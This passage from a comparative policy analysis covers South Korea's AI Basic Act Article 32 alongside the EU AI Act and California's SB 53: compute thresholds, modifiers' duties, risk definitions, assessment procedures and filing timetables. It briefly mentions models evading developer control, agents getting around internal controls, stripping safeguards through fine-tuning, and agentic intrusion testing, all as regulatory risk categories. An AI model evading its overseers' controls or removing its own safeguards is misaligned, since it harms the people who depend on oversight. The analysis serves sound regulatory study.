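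SB 53 explicitly mentions reinforcement learning, and the general wording of the Korean draft and the EU recital appears to cover it. All three regimes therefore probably count it, but not the same parts of it. A fixed list of what to include would help regulators more than a better formula, because in these examples a wrong assumption about chip speed changed the total by 17%, while a decision about synthetic data could multiply it many times over.

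### When a modifier takes on the duties

Many companies adapt models that others have trained, such as by fine-tuning them on medical records or legal documents, or training them further to write better code. Article 3(1) of the August 2026 draft applies the Article 32 duties to the developer of in-scope AI and to any AI business operator that brings AI into scope through a "substantial modification". According to BSA, such an operator takes on all the duties, and the draft doesn't define "substantial".

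MSIT's non-binding guideline of January 2026 gives more help. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports that the company that trained the AI normally has the duties, but that a company further down the supply chain may become responsible if it substantially modifies the system. The guideline's examples are:

- retraining at least a third of the parameters;
- fine-tuning that changes what the system is for or how risky it is;
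- changing the architecture;
- integrating the system with high-impact AI;
- changing where or how it is deployed so that its use expands.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is also one third, but of the original model's training compute, and the modification has to use more than that. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier doesn't know its training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

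Korea's example of a third of the parameters and the EU's threshold of a third of the compute give very different results. Fine-tuning all 400 billion parameters of developer A's model on a billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the original training compute. This could adjust every parameter and so meet the Korean example, yet fall far below the EU threshold. A company could also use a great deal of compute without retraining any of the original parameters, because some fine-tuning methods leave them unchanged and train a small set of added ones.

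The last two Korean examples need no training, so they could never bring a model over a compute threshold. They make sense only as ways of moving responsibility for AI that is already covered. But the clause in the August draft, as BSA describes it, is about modifications that bring AI into scope for the first time. If a company downloads a model that already meets all three conditions and trains away its safeguards, it hasn't brought anything into scope, so the clause doesn't seem to apply. The company might still have the duties as a developer, because according to Eichen, MSIT treats a modification that significantly affects performance as a form of development. The notice should make this explicit, since removing safeguards is one of the more dangerous things a modifier can do.

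### The same model under three laws

Suppose one company trains a general-purpose base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. An unrelated company buys access to the parameters and trains the model further with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Suppose also that the resulting model meets Korea's two other conditions and that neither company rebuts the EU's presumption.

| | Company that trained the base model | Company that modified it |
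|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** (August 2026 draft) | No Article 32 duties | All Article 32 duties, if the modification is "substantial" |
| **European Union** | All systemic-risk duties for the base model | Becomes a provider of a systemic-risk model, with duties centred on its modification |
| **California** | Not a frontier developer | Probably not a frontier developer |

In Korea, the base model is below the threshold and the modified model is above it. The modifier added well over a third to the original compute, which is probably substantial, so the modifier has all the duties and the first company has none.

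In the EU, the base model is eight times over the threshold, so the first company has duties from the start. The modifier used 37.5% of the original compute, just above the one-third cutoff, so it becomes a provider too. Recital 109 of the AI Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification, for example adding details of the new training data to the existing documentation. It is less clear how that limit applies to systemic risk, because a modifier can hardly test its changes for danger without testing the whole model.

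California differs in that its law may treat the modified model as a frontier model without treating either company as a frontier developer. The model appears to qualify because SB 53 counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The first company used 8 × 10^25 and the second 3 × 10^25. The second company arguably inherits the original run, since the statute counts it towards the model's total. The more natural reading is that each company answers only for the compute it used itself, so neither is a frontier developer.

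Small changes to the numbers alter the outcome. A modifier that used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be below the EU's one-third mark, at about 31%, but the Korean total would still be 1.05 × 10^26. If a single company had done all the training, both Korea and California would cover it.

### Whether a modifier should answer for everything

BSA objects that fine-tuning, further training and adapting a model to a particular use are routine, and that companies can't tell which of these would trigger the duties. The uncertainty is worst when the base model is just below the threshold. If a base model took 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier could bring the total to 10^26 by adding 10^24, about 1%. At the prices in the earlier cost estimate, the added computing would cost roughly $1.4 million, against about $140 million for the base model. The modifier would then have either all the duties or none, depending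 on how one undefined word is interpreted.

BSA also argues that the draft assigns risk management to the company least able to do it. Article 32 requires risk management across the AI's whole lifecycle, including the original training, but fine-tuning someone else's model doesn't give a company access to the training data, the evaluation results or the list of known weaknesses. BSA wants the fine-tuning company's duties limited to the risks of its own modification. It also asks that the base model's developer not be automatically responsible for what others later do with the model.

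Each request is reasonable, but together they would leave some risks unassessed. In the example, the first company has no Article 32 duties because its model is below the threshold. If the modifier had to assess only its own changes, nobody would have to assess dangers from the first 8 × 10^25 FLOP of training, nearly three-quarters of the total. The EU can limit a modifier's duties more safely because its lower threshold would usually already cover the developer of such a base model. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, so it can't simply copy that limit.

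MSIT's best reply is that developers could otherwise avoid Article 32 by splitting the training. One company could stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a friendly company could finish the training. Eichen reports that, under MSIT's guidance, a company that outsources development may itself count as the developer if it has enough control over the design. That rule addresses the crudest version of the split, but it doesn't cover companies that really are independent unless all the training is counted, whoever did it. CCIA's request to exempt every fine-tuned model from the compute threshold has the same problem, because a developer could make the base model as small as it liked and call the rest fine-tuning.

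The splitting argument justifies adding the compute together and making someone responsible for the finished model, but it doesn't show that the modifier must account for decisions it never saw. A modifier can test the finished model for dangerous abilities without the original training data, and a company that spends about $42 million on 3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training can usually insist on seeing the seller's test results. But it can't reconstruct how the seller chose its data, especially if it downloaded the model for free. A better notice would require the modifier to assess how the whole model now behaves, let it rely on the first developer's documentation, and excuse it from explaining earlier training it can't examine. It would also set a minimum size for a substantial modification, with an exception for changes that clearly make a model more dangerous.

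### Model or system

All of these calculations assume that training compute is counted per model. Article 32 refers to an AI system, which can contain several models. For example, an assistant might send each question to one of three models, each trained separately with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. None of the models reaches the threshold alone. If their compute is added together, the assistant has 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and meets the compute condition, even though it may be no more capable than the best of the three.

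CCIA made a related complaint in 2025, arguing that the draft decree's threshold for systems mixes up the computation used for training, fine-tuning and deployment. BSA, which also wants the duties to apply to models, expects the working group that MSIT set up in March 2026 to look at the question. Both associations are right about the compute condition, although they represent companies that would have less paperwork if the duties applied to models.

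There is a case for keeping systems in the law, because the same model is more dangerous with access to the internet and a company's passwords than in a chat window, and a filter around the model can make it safer. An assessment of the model alone would miss both effects. MSIT could still apply the threshold to each model, make its developer assess the main ways in which others are likely to use it, and leave a company that builds a product with it to deal with what that company adds. The January guideline is already close to this approach, because it places the duties on the company that trained the AI. The Safety Notice could confirm the approach, but it can't change the word "system" in the Act, so a lasting solution probably requires an amendment.

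## Identifying, assessing and reducing risk

A company with the Article 32 duties must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle, but the AI Basic Act doesn't specify how. The EU and Californian rules describe the same task at much greater length. Under all three regimes, the developer does this work and makes the first judgment about whether its model is safe enough, and it doesn't need official approval before release. The regimes differ mainly in which dangers the developer must look for and what it must do when it finds a serious one.

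### The harm each law is meant to prevent

Korea's Safety Notice defines risk, and the definition changed between the two drafts. The September 2025 draft, according to Bae, Kim & Lee, defined risk as the possibility that using an AI system would infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, "limited to technically foreseeable cases". Article 2 of the August 2026 draft, as BSA quotes it, defines risk as the possibility of harm to life, bodily safety or fundamental rights at any point in the AI lifecycle, together with the severity of the potential damage.

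The newer wording is an improvement because it has no foreseeability limit. Large models acquire abilities that nobody planned, and under the earlier wording a developer could have argued that such an ability was not technically foreseeable. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, MSIT's non-binding guideline of January 2026 covers "reasonably foreseeable" risks. This is a more familiar legal test, based on what a careful developer would have expected.

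Korea's draft definition of risk is very broad because it covers infringements of fundamental rights. BSA points out that Articles 10 to 37 of the Constitution protect equality, choice of occupation, privacy, free expression, reputation and property, among much else. A model that leaks private conversations therefore poses a risk under the definition even if nobody is physically harmed. The Enforcement Decree applies only to systems that could have a wide and serious effect, but for those systems the draft definition covers small infringements as well as large ones.

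The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that signatories always have to assess:

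- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, such as automated attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the targeted distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

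SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up across separate incidents. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to a thousand people in separate conversations, that would not be a catastrophic risk, even if more than 50 of them died.

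The table applies the three definitions to four hazards, assuming that the model and its developer are already in scope.

| Hazard | South Korea (August 2026 draft) | European Union (Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Covered, as a threat to life | Named risk | Covered, if the help is expert-level and more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury |
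| Autonomous cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property and injures nobody | Probably covered, through the right to property | Named risk | Covered |
| Mass manipulation of voters | Probably covered, through political rights | Named risk | Not covered |
| Biased ranking of job applicants in products built on the model | Covered, through the right to equality | Not named; the provider must judge whether it is systemic | Not covered |

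Korea's definition is the broadest but gives developers the least direction. It includes biological weapons, but nothing in Article 32 or the quoted parts of the draft requires developers to test for them specifically. A developer could fill its risk list with bias, privacy leaks and wrong answers, which all belong there, and cover weapons in a single line.

BSA wants MSIT to define "risk" and "safety incident" more narrowly, by concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. The August draft essentially treats a safety incident as a risk that has become real, so the definition of "risk" also affects what companies must report. BSA warns that a company could assess fewer risks in order to have less to report.

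The warning is plausible, although leaving a risk off a list wouldn't change the legal definition. But the remedy would do more than fix reporting. If "risk" meant only death, serious injury and major property damage, developers would no longer have to look for discrimination or invasions of privacy, even though the decree uses effects on fundamental rights to decide which systems are in scope. MSIT could instead keep the broad definition of risk and set a higher bar for incidents, so that developers would have to consider many kinds of harm but report only the serious ones.

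### What a Korean developer has to do

The AI lifecycle starts with design, but Article 32 applies only to a system whose training has reached 10^26 FLOP. By the time a training run passes this total, the developer has already chosen the training data and the model's architecture, so a literal reading requires it to manage the risks of stages that finished before it had any duty. It is more sensible to read the law as meaning that a developer planning such a large run should start managing risks at the planning stage, since it can estimate the total in advance. The EU makes this clearer by requiring a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that its model *will* meet the condition for systemic risk.

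MSIT's January 2026 guideline supplies the procedure. According to Eichen, a developer should look for systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and potential misuse. It should draw evidence from research, past incidents and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It should document the assessments and update them every quarter.

To assess each risk, the developer considers its severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability. The assessors come from several disciplines and form a group independent of the company's development, business and marketing teams. The developer then ranks the risks by severity and likelihood and prepares mitigations for each. More serious risks need approval at a higher level. Once the mitigations are in place, the developer repeats the assessment to check whether they worked.

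Eichen writes "must" for most of these steps, but the guideline is only advisory. The Act itself contains much less:

| Step | Article 32 (binding) | January 2026 guideline (advisory) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Identify risks throughout the lifecycle | Use research, past incidents and red-teaming; update every quarter |
| Assess | Assess the risks | Weigh five listed factors; use a group independent of development, business and marketing |
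| Reduce | Mitigate the risks | Rank the risks, plan measures for each, seek higher approval for serious ones, then reassess |
| Organise | Set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents | Set up a dedicated response team and train staff |
| Record | Submit the results to MSIT | Document assessments and safety measures |

The Safety Notice is supposed to connect the two columns. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the September 2025 draft specified methods for identifying, assessing and mitigating risk, and they describe the duties as a minimum. In its submission on the August 2026 draft, BSA objects to the definitions, scope and reporting deadlines but doesn't mention quarterly updates or an independent assessment group. Either those steps are only in the guideline, or BSA's members find them acceptable. The second explanation is quite possible, because large AI companies already have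 safety teams.

Ignoring the guideline would not in itself break the law. MSIT would have to show that the developer had failed to assess or mitigate risk at all, or had done it so badly that it didn't count. That would be easy to show if the developer had no records, but hard if its records were thin but complete. If the final Notice required an independent group and regular updates, officials could check for both.

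Several practical points are unclear even with the guideline. Eichen doesn't mention a board member or executive who answers for the results. The rule for high-impact AI is stricter. According to Baker Botts, operators must name a responsible manager and publish contact details. Baker Botts also describes risk management for high-impact AI as running from design through retirement, but neither Eichen nor Digital Policy Alert describes a specific step for retiring a model under Article 32. A developer that withdraws a model might at least need to secure or delete the parameters and warn customers whose products depend on it. A developer that has already published the parameters for download can't effectively withdraw the model, so it should assess that risk before publication.

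Companies that already follow foreign standards should find the Korean process familiar. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the draft guideline referred to EU and American standards. Baker Botts reports that the September 2025 drafts matched their requirements to the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Some Korean firms have also built their own methods. KT, a telecoms company, studied the Act while developing the method published in its *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025). This method tests models against a list of risks adapted to Korea and covers development through to operation.

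### The EU: deciding in advance how much risk is too much

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and mitigate risks, including those from the model's development, release and use. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code sets out a procedure for meeting these duties.

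A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risk. During development, it runs lighter evaluations at points chosen in advance, for example whenever training compute reaches a certain level. Before release, it carries out the full process. It identifies the systemic risks, writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm, and collects evidence from the scientific literature, incident data and tests of the model. The tests can include question sets, red-teaming and experiments that measure how much the model helps people carry out a dangerous task. The signatory uses all this to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

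The signatory then compares the estimate with acceptance criteria it has already set. For each named risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. Because the signatory chooses the tiers itself, it could set them too high. But it has to choose and justify them in its framework before it has a finished model to sell, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

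The Code's examples of mitigations include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. It treats security separately, because someone who steals a model's parameters can remove most of these safeguards. A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups other than governments. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

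Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two main exceptions. The signatory can skip this evaluation if it shows that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Inside the company, the Code assigns separate responsibilities for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring that work and checking it independently.

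The Korean guideline is voluntary, like the EU Code, but the statute it supplements is much less detailed. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires even a provider that hasn't signed the Code to run adversarial tests and protect its model against theft, whereas neither duty appears in Article 32 of the Korean statute.

### California: a framework the developer must follow

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. They include the capability thresholds that signal a possible catastrophic risk, the mitigations, the use of third parties to assess the risk and the mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights (parameters) and the company's internal governance. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

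The law therefore regulates how a developer describes its approach to risk more than the approach itself. It doesn't set a threshold for dangerous capability or list acceptable mitigations. A developer has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to use any for a particular model. A developer would arguably comply by writing that it brings in outside assessors only when its own staff think it useful.

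Still, if a developer's published framework promises not to release a model above a certain threshold without particular safeguards, releasing one without them breaks the law. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the developer is carrying out its framework. One drawback is that a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Publication reduces the temptation to be vague, since customers, journalists and rivals can compare the frameworks.

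SB 53 deals with internal use more clearly than the South Korean and EU rules do. A developer may use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, and the model might write code for the company's systems or find ways around the controls on it during that time. The developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the developer must review its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

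In the EU, the duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, although the Code extends risk assessment to their development. It is unclear whether Korea's duties cover unreleased models. According to Eichen, MSIT's decree and guidelines treat an AI developer as a company that develops *and provides* AI. A laboratory that kept its strongest model for its own use might therefore have no Article 32 duties for it, even if the model exceeded the compute threshold. The Notice could fix this by stating that the duties of a company that already provides AI extend to models it hasn't released.

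### A biological hazard under the three procedures

Developer C from the earlier comparison has a general-purpose model trained on 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue of $5 billion. In this example, C has also signed the EU Code, and its model meets all three Korean conditions. Before release, C runs a controlled study in which 100 volunteers with basic training in biology plan the production of a dangerous pathogen, without making anything. Half may use only a search engine, and the other half may also use the model without its safeguards. Specialists judge that 4 of the 50 plans from the search group would work, compared with 15 of the 50 from the model group, so the model has raised the success rate from 8% to 30%.

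**European Union.** C had to test for this because help with biological attacks is one of the four named risks. Suppose that under its framework the risk is unacceptable if the model more than doubles novices' success rate. The result is nearly four times the search group's rate, so C can't release the model as it is. C trains the model to refuse such requests, adds filters and repeats the study with new volunteers. This time 5 of 50 plans (10%) would work, which seems comfortably below the 16% limit.

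The safety margin matters here because, with only 50 people, a result of 10% is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%, and the top of that range is above the limit. C would need a larger study or stronger safeguards. It would also bring in outside evaluators, unless an exception applied, and have red-teamers try to get past the filters. It would protect the parameters too, because a thief who removed the safeguards would have the 30% version.

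**California.** C's framework must contain some method for recognising this danger, and C must apply it. If the framework uses the same limit and promises not to release a model above it, C has to improve the safeguards here too. But SB 53 has no rule on safety margins, so C could write a framework that accepted the 10% result without adding one. C might also argue that the information its model provides falls outside the definition, which excludes information already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The search group had the same public information and did much worse, which suggests that the model helped by assembling and correcting it. The exclusion therefore shouldn't help C much, but the statute leaves C to make that judgment first.

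**South Korea.** Help with a biological weapon is a risk under the August 2026 draft because it threatens life. The January guideline recommends red-teaming and attention to misuse, which would probably lead C to identify the same risk. An independent group inside C would assess the risk, senior managers would approve the safeguards, and C would reassess the model afterwards. But neither Article 32 nor the guideline, as Eichen describes it, sets a limit against which to compare the 30% or the 10%.

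The ranking step could also mislead C. Many companies score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A biological attack might score 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, giving 5. Mildly defamatory answers might score 2 and 5, giving 10 and a higher rank. But a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people means an average of 10 deaths a year. Eichen doesn't describe a formula in the guideline, so C can avoid this mistake, but nothing stops C from making it. The EU judges each named risk against its own limit, so a common nuisance can't lower the priority of a rare catastrophe.

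C would probably do the same study for all three places and sell the same safeguarded model in each, so in practice Korean users would benefit from the EU's rules. They couldn't count on this if a developer sold only in Korea or released its model there first.

### Whether a developer must ever withhold a model

A signatory to the EU Code commits to proceeding with development, release or use only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can also require a provider to take such steps, whether or not the provider signed the Code. California has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have prohibited release where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 lets the developer decide under its own framework.

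Article 32 doesn't require a developer to withhold a model either. It requires developers to mitigate risks, which means making them less severe, but it sets no level that the remaining risk must stay below. A developer that reduced a grave risk slightly could claim to have mitigated it. Withholding the model would arguably be required only if no other measure reduced the risk at all. MSIT can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but a company that has assessed the risk, taken some measures and submitted the results doesn't seem to have committed one, even if the model is still dangerous.

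Korea has reasonable grounds for restraint. Experts disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, and a fixed limit in law could soon be wrong. Almost all the models near the threshold are foreign, so if MSIT kept one off the Korean market, people elsewhere could still use it to cause harm in Korea. The last argument is weaker for Korean developers, whose models might not be available elsewhere. These arguments also don't explain why the law couldn't require each developer to set its own limit, justify it and keep to it. California does much the same, so this requirement would suit a light-touch law.

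Article 32 also has no specific rules on the security of model parameters or on AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using outside services. MSIT addresses security partly through guidelines. On 8 July it issued one on major AI security threats and another on running red teams, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026). On 25 June 2026, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and others introduced a bill that would require companies to set an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, according to 안. A developer covered by Article 32 should arguably do both already to mitigate risk, but the bill would make the duty explicit and apply it more widely.

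### The Korean AI Safety Institute

South Korea has a public body, the AI Safety Institute, that could check developers' assessments but has no power to make them cooperate. The institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the Act, and is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research centre. Article 12 of the Act now gives it a statutory basis and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and supporting the safety work under Article 32.

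Kim Myung-joo, director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, described the institute's first two years in a November 2026 interview with ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). The institute evaluated models in the government's programme to build Korean foundation models. It also helped assess AI systems before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly put them into use, and studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean research body. Kim argued that foreign test results are not enough, because a model can be safe when questioned in English and less safe in Korean. This is a practical reason to have a national institute, since a developer in California may test thoroughly and still miss a weakness that appears only in Korean.

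The institute's methods are changing as agents become more common. Question-and-answer tests can't show what an agent will do, so Kim wants evaluators to watch it work through whole tasks in a simulated environment. In a cyber test, for example, the agent would have to find a weakness, enter a system and reach a target, rather than solve isolated security puzzles. These tests take longer, need many repetitions and use much more computing power. The institute has asked the government for a shared test facility, cut off from outside networks, so that a misbehaving agent can't damage other systems.

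Kim doesn't expect the institute to do all the testing itself and wants specialist firms to take on particular fields. Some already exist. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reports for the Electronic Times on visits to the institute and Selectstar, a private company that evaluates how trustworthy AI services are. The institute also helps Korean companies follow foreign rules. Members of its staff translated and explained the EU Code for Korean readers (Chio, Song and colleagues, in *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Kim also wants other countries to accept Korean test results so that companies don't have to repeat similar evaluations in each market.

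The institute's main obstacle is getting access to models before release. Kim told ZDNet Korea that companies don't invite it to evaluate a model just because it wants to, and that it needs diplomacy and new rules to secure this access. He also said the institute can't permit or stop a release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. The evaluations he listed were of Korean models or of systems in use at Korean organisations, but the models most likely to meet the Article 32 threshold belong to American companies that don't have to give the institute access.

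ITIF proposes amending Article 12 to authorise the post-deployment tests it recommends. The same amendment could give the institute the earlier access that Kim wants, but only for the few models that meet all three Article 32 conditions. MSIT would still have to decide what happens when the institute and a developer disagree about the result.

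## Submitting results to the regulator and informing the public

After a company has assessed and reduced the risks of a system under Article 32, it must submit the results to MSIT. The Act covers this duty in one sentence and leaves the details to the Safety Notice, which MSIT does not appear to have issued in final form by early December 2026. The EU and California specify in much more detail what developers must hand over or publish, and when.

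### What the Korean file contains

A company's submission to the regulator must cover the risk management and the system for handling accidents that Article 32 requires, but the Act doesn't specify what the submission must contain. A company could read "results" narrowly and send a two-page letter in which it lists its risks and says it has dealt with them. On a broader reading, it would also send the tests, the data and the reasons for its conclusions.

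MSIT seems to want detailed submissions. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the draft guideline of September 2025 explained how to document the safety work, what evidence to provide and how to submit it. Baker Botts adds that the draft included forms, and advises companies to keep records and cooperate if the ministry wants to verify them. Shin & Kim note that the minister can also investigate whether a company has properly submitted its results.

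In the earlier example, developer C's model helped novices plan a biological attack. The short letter might state only that C had reduced the risk of biological misuse. A fuller file would give the study's results with and without safeguards, the number of volunteers and C's reasons for releasing the model. An official could then judge whether the study was large enough to trust. The Notice should therefore require developers to submit the method and results of any test they rely on.

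### When the Korean file is due

According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 draft of the Notice required a company to file within three months of confirmation that its system was covered, within one month of a material change or a new risk, and once a year after that. Incident reports had a separate deadline.

It isn't clear what "confirmation" means here, since the Act's confirmation procedure is only for high-impact AI. If it means the company's own conclusion, a company can postpone the deadline by taking longer to decide. It would be better to start the three months on the day training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, which a developer can establish from its records. The three months would then include the time the developer needs to judge the other two conditions.

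Companies could apply the one-month deadline inconsistently. Users constantly find new ways around the safeguards of a popular chatbot, and each could count as a new risk under the broad definition in the August 2026 draft. A cautious company might file every few weeks, while a less cautious one might decide that none of these workarounds is a new risk and not file.

It is unclear whether the August 2026 draft keeps any of these deadlines. BSA describes the draft's schedule for reporting incidents and objects to it at length, but mentions no routine filing dates. Perhaps the draft left those dates unchanged and BSA's members find them acceptable. But MSIT changed the incident deadlines between the two drafts, so it may have changed the routine ones too. Without a final Notice, no date is binding, and MSIT would struggle to show that any particular filing was late.

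### The EU: a notice, a framework and a report on each model

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will meet the condition for systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers should estimate total compute before the main training run, so a provider planning a very large run will usually have to notify the Commission before the run starts.

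A provider that has signed the Code of Practice then has four weeks from the notification to complete its safety framework, and must in any case finish at least two weeks before release. The Commission's AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

The signatory also writes a Model Report for each model. The report includes:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it expects people to use it;
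- the reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of the risk assessment, with random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and security measures;
- any reports by outside evaluators.

The signatory must give the AI Office this report by the day of release. If the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

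Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the stricter systemic-risk tier.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code must still notify the Commission, keep technical documentation and supply it on request, but it doesn't have to follow the Code's timetable. However, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (인공지능안전연구소, 2026), the Korean AI Safety Institute's announcement of its guide to the Code, warns that these providers may face a heavier burden when they have to prove compliance.

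### California: publication first

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer publishes its safety framework on its own website. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can include this information in a longer document, such as the "system card" that many AI companies publish with a new model.

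Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services one routine filing that the public doesn't see, a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They file it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and send to the office in writing. California's public-records law doesn't apply to these summaries.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, but no official routinely receives it.

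### One release under three timetables

Suppose C has signed the EU Code and is training its first frontier model, so it has no earlier documents to reuse. It settles its plans on 1 February 2027 and starts training on 1 March with 30,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 10 March and the Korean and Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP on 5 June. It ends on 24 June at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model meets all three Korean conditions, and C releases it everywhere on 1 September. The Korean dates follow the September 2025 draft, which the final Notice may change.

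| Date | Event | South Korea (September 2025 draft) | European Union (Code signatory) | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | C settles the training plan | Nothing due | Notice to the Commission by 15 February | Nothing due |
| 1 March | Training starts | Nothing due | Framework complete by 15 March; copy to the AI Office within five business days | C becomes a large frontier developer and must have a published framework |
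| 5 June | Training passes 10^26 FLOP | Three-month period may start | Nothing new due | Nothing new due |
| 1 July | C's staff start using the model | Nothing due | Nothing new due | Any assessment of this use goes into C's next summary to the state |
| 1 September | Release | Nothing due yet | Model Report due, or an interim report with the rest by 22 September | Transparency report published |
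| 5 September to 1 December | Model in use | First file due, depending on when the three months started | Updates if the case for release no longer holds | Further summaries on internal use |
| 10 January 2028 | C releases a substantially improved version | New file by 10 February | Updated Model Report complete before release; copy to the AI Office within five business days | New transparency report at or before release |

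Even under the interpretation that gives the earliest deadline, MSIT receives its first file four days after the model's public release. If the three months start only at release, the file arrives on 1 December. MSIT may also receive the file for the improved version late. The EU and California both require C to finish its new document by release, but MSIT may have to wait another month.

A late filing can include evidence from real use, which testers can't fully predict. To get that evidence without delaying everything else, MSIT could require a short filing at release, with the main test results and the reasons for releasing the model, and a fuller one three months later. This would resemble the EU's interim report, but with more time to submit the rest.

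### Who gets to read the results

Article 32 doesn't require the company or MSIT to publish the Korean file. MSIT could presumably share it with the AI Safety Institute, and the National Assembly can demand documents from ministries. South Korea's information disclosure law also lets people request official documents, but it exempts business secrets whose release would seriously harm a company. That exemption doesn't cover information needed to protect life or health from dangers a business creates, so a journalist could argue for the release of at least part of the file. But South Korea has no equivalent of the EU's list, so the journalist might not know the file exists.

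The high-impact rules require more public disclosure. Baker Botts and Asia Business Daily report that the draft texts of autumn 2025 required operators of high-impact AI to publish the main contents of their risk management, explanation and user-protection plans, except for trade secrets. A small company that ranks job applicants could therefore have to tell the public more about its risk management than the developer of a frontier model does, which is hard to justify by the size of the possible harm.

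Confidentiality lets C give a regulator the exact prompts that defeated its safeguards, the weak points in its security and the details of its biological study. Publishing these would help attackers and competitors. A regulator that receives such files from several developers can also compare their methods and notice if one skipped a test that the others ran.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell whether the regulator reads the files or acts on them. That matters more in Korea because MSIT also promotes the AI industry and funds the programme to build Korean foundation models. The ministry might be reluctant to question a company it wants to succeed. Article 32 doesn't require the ministry to answer submissions, evaluate them or report to anyone on what it has learned.

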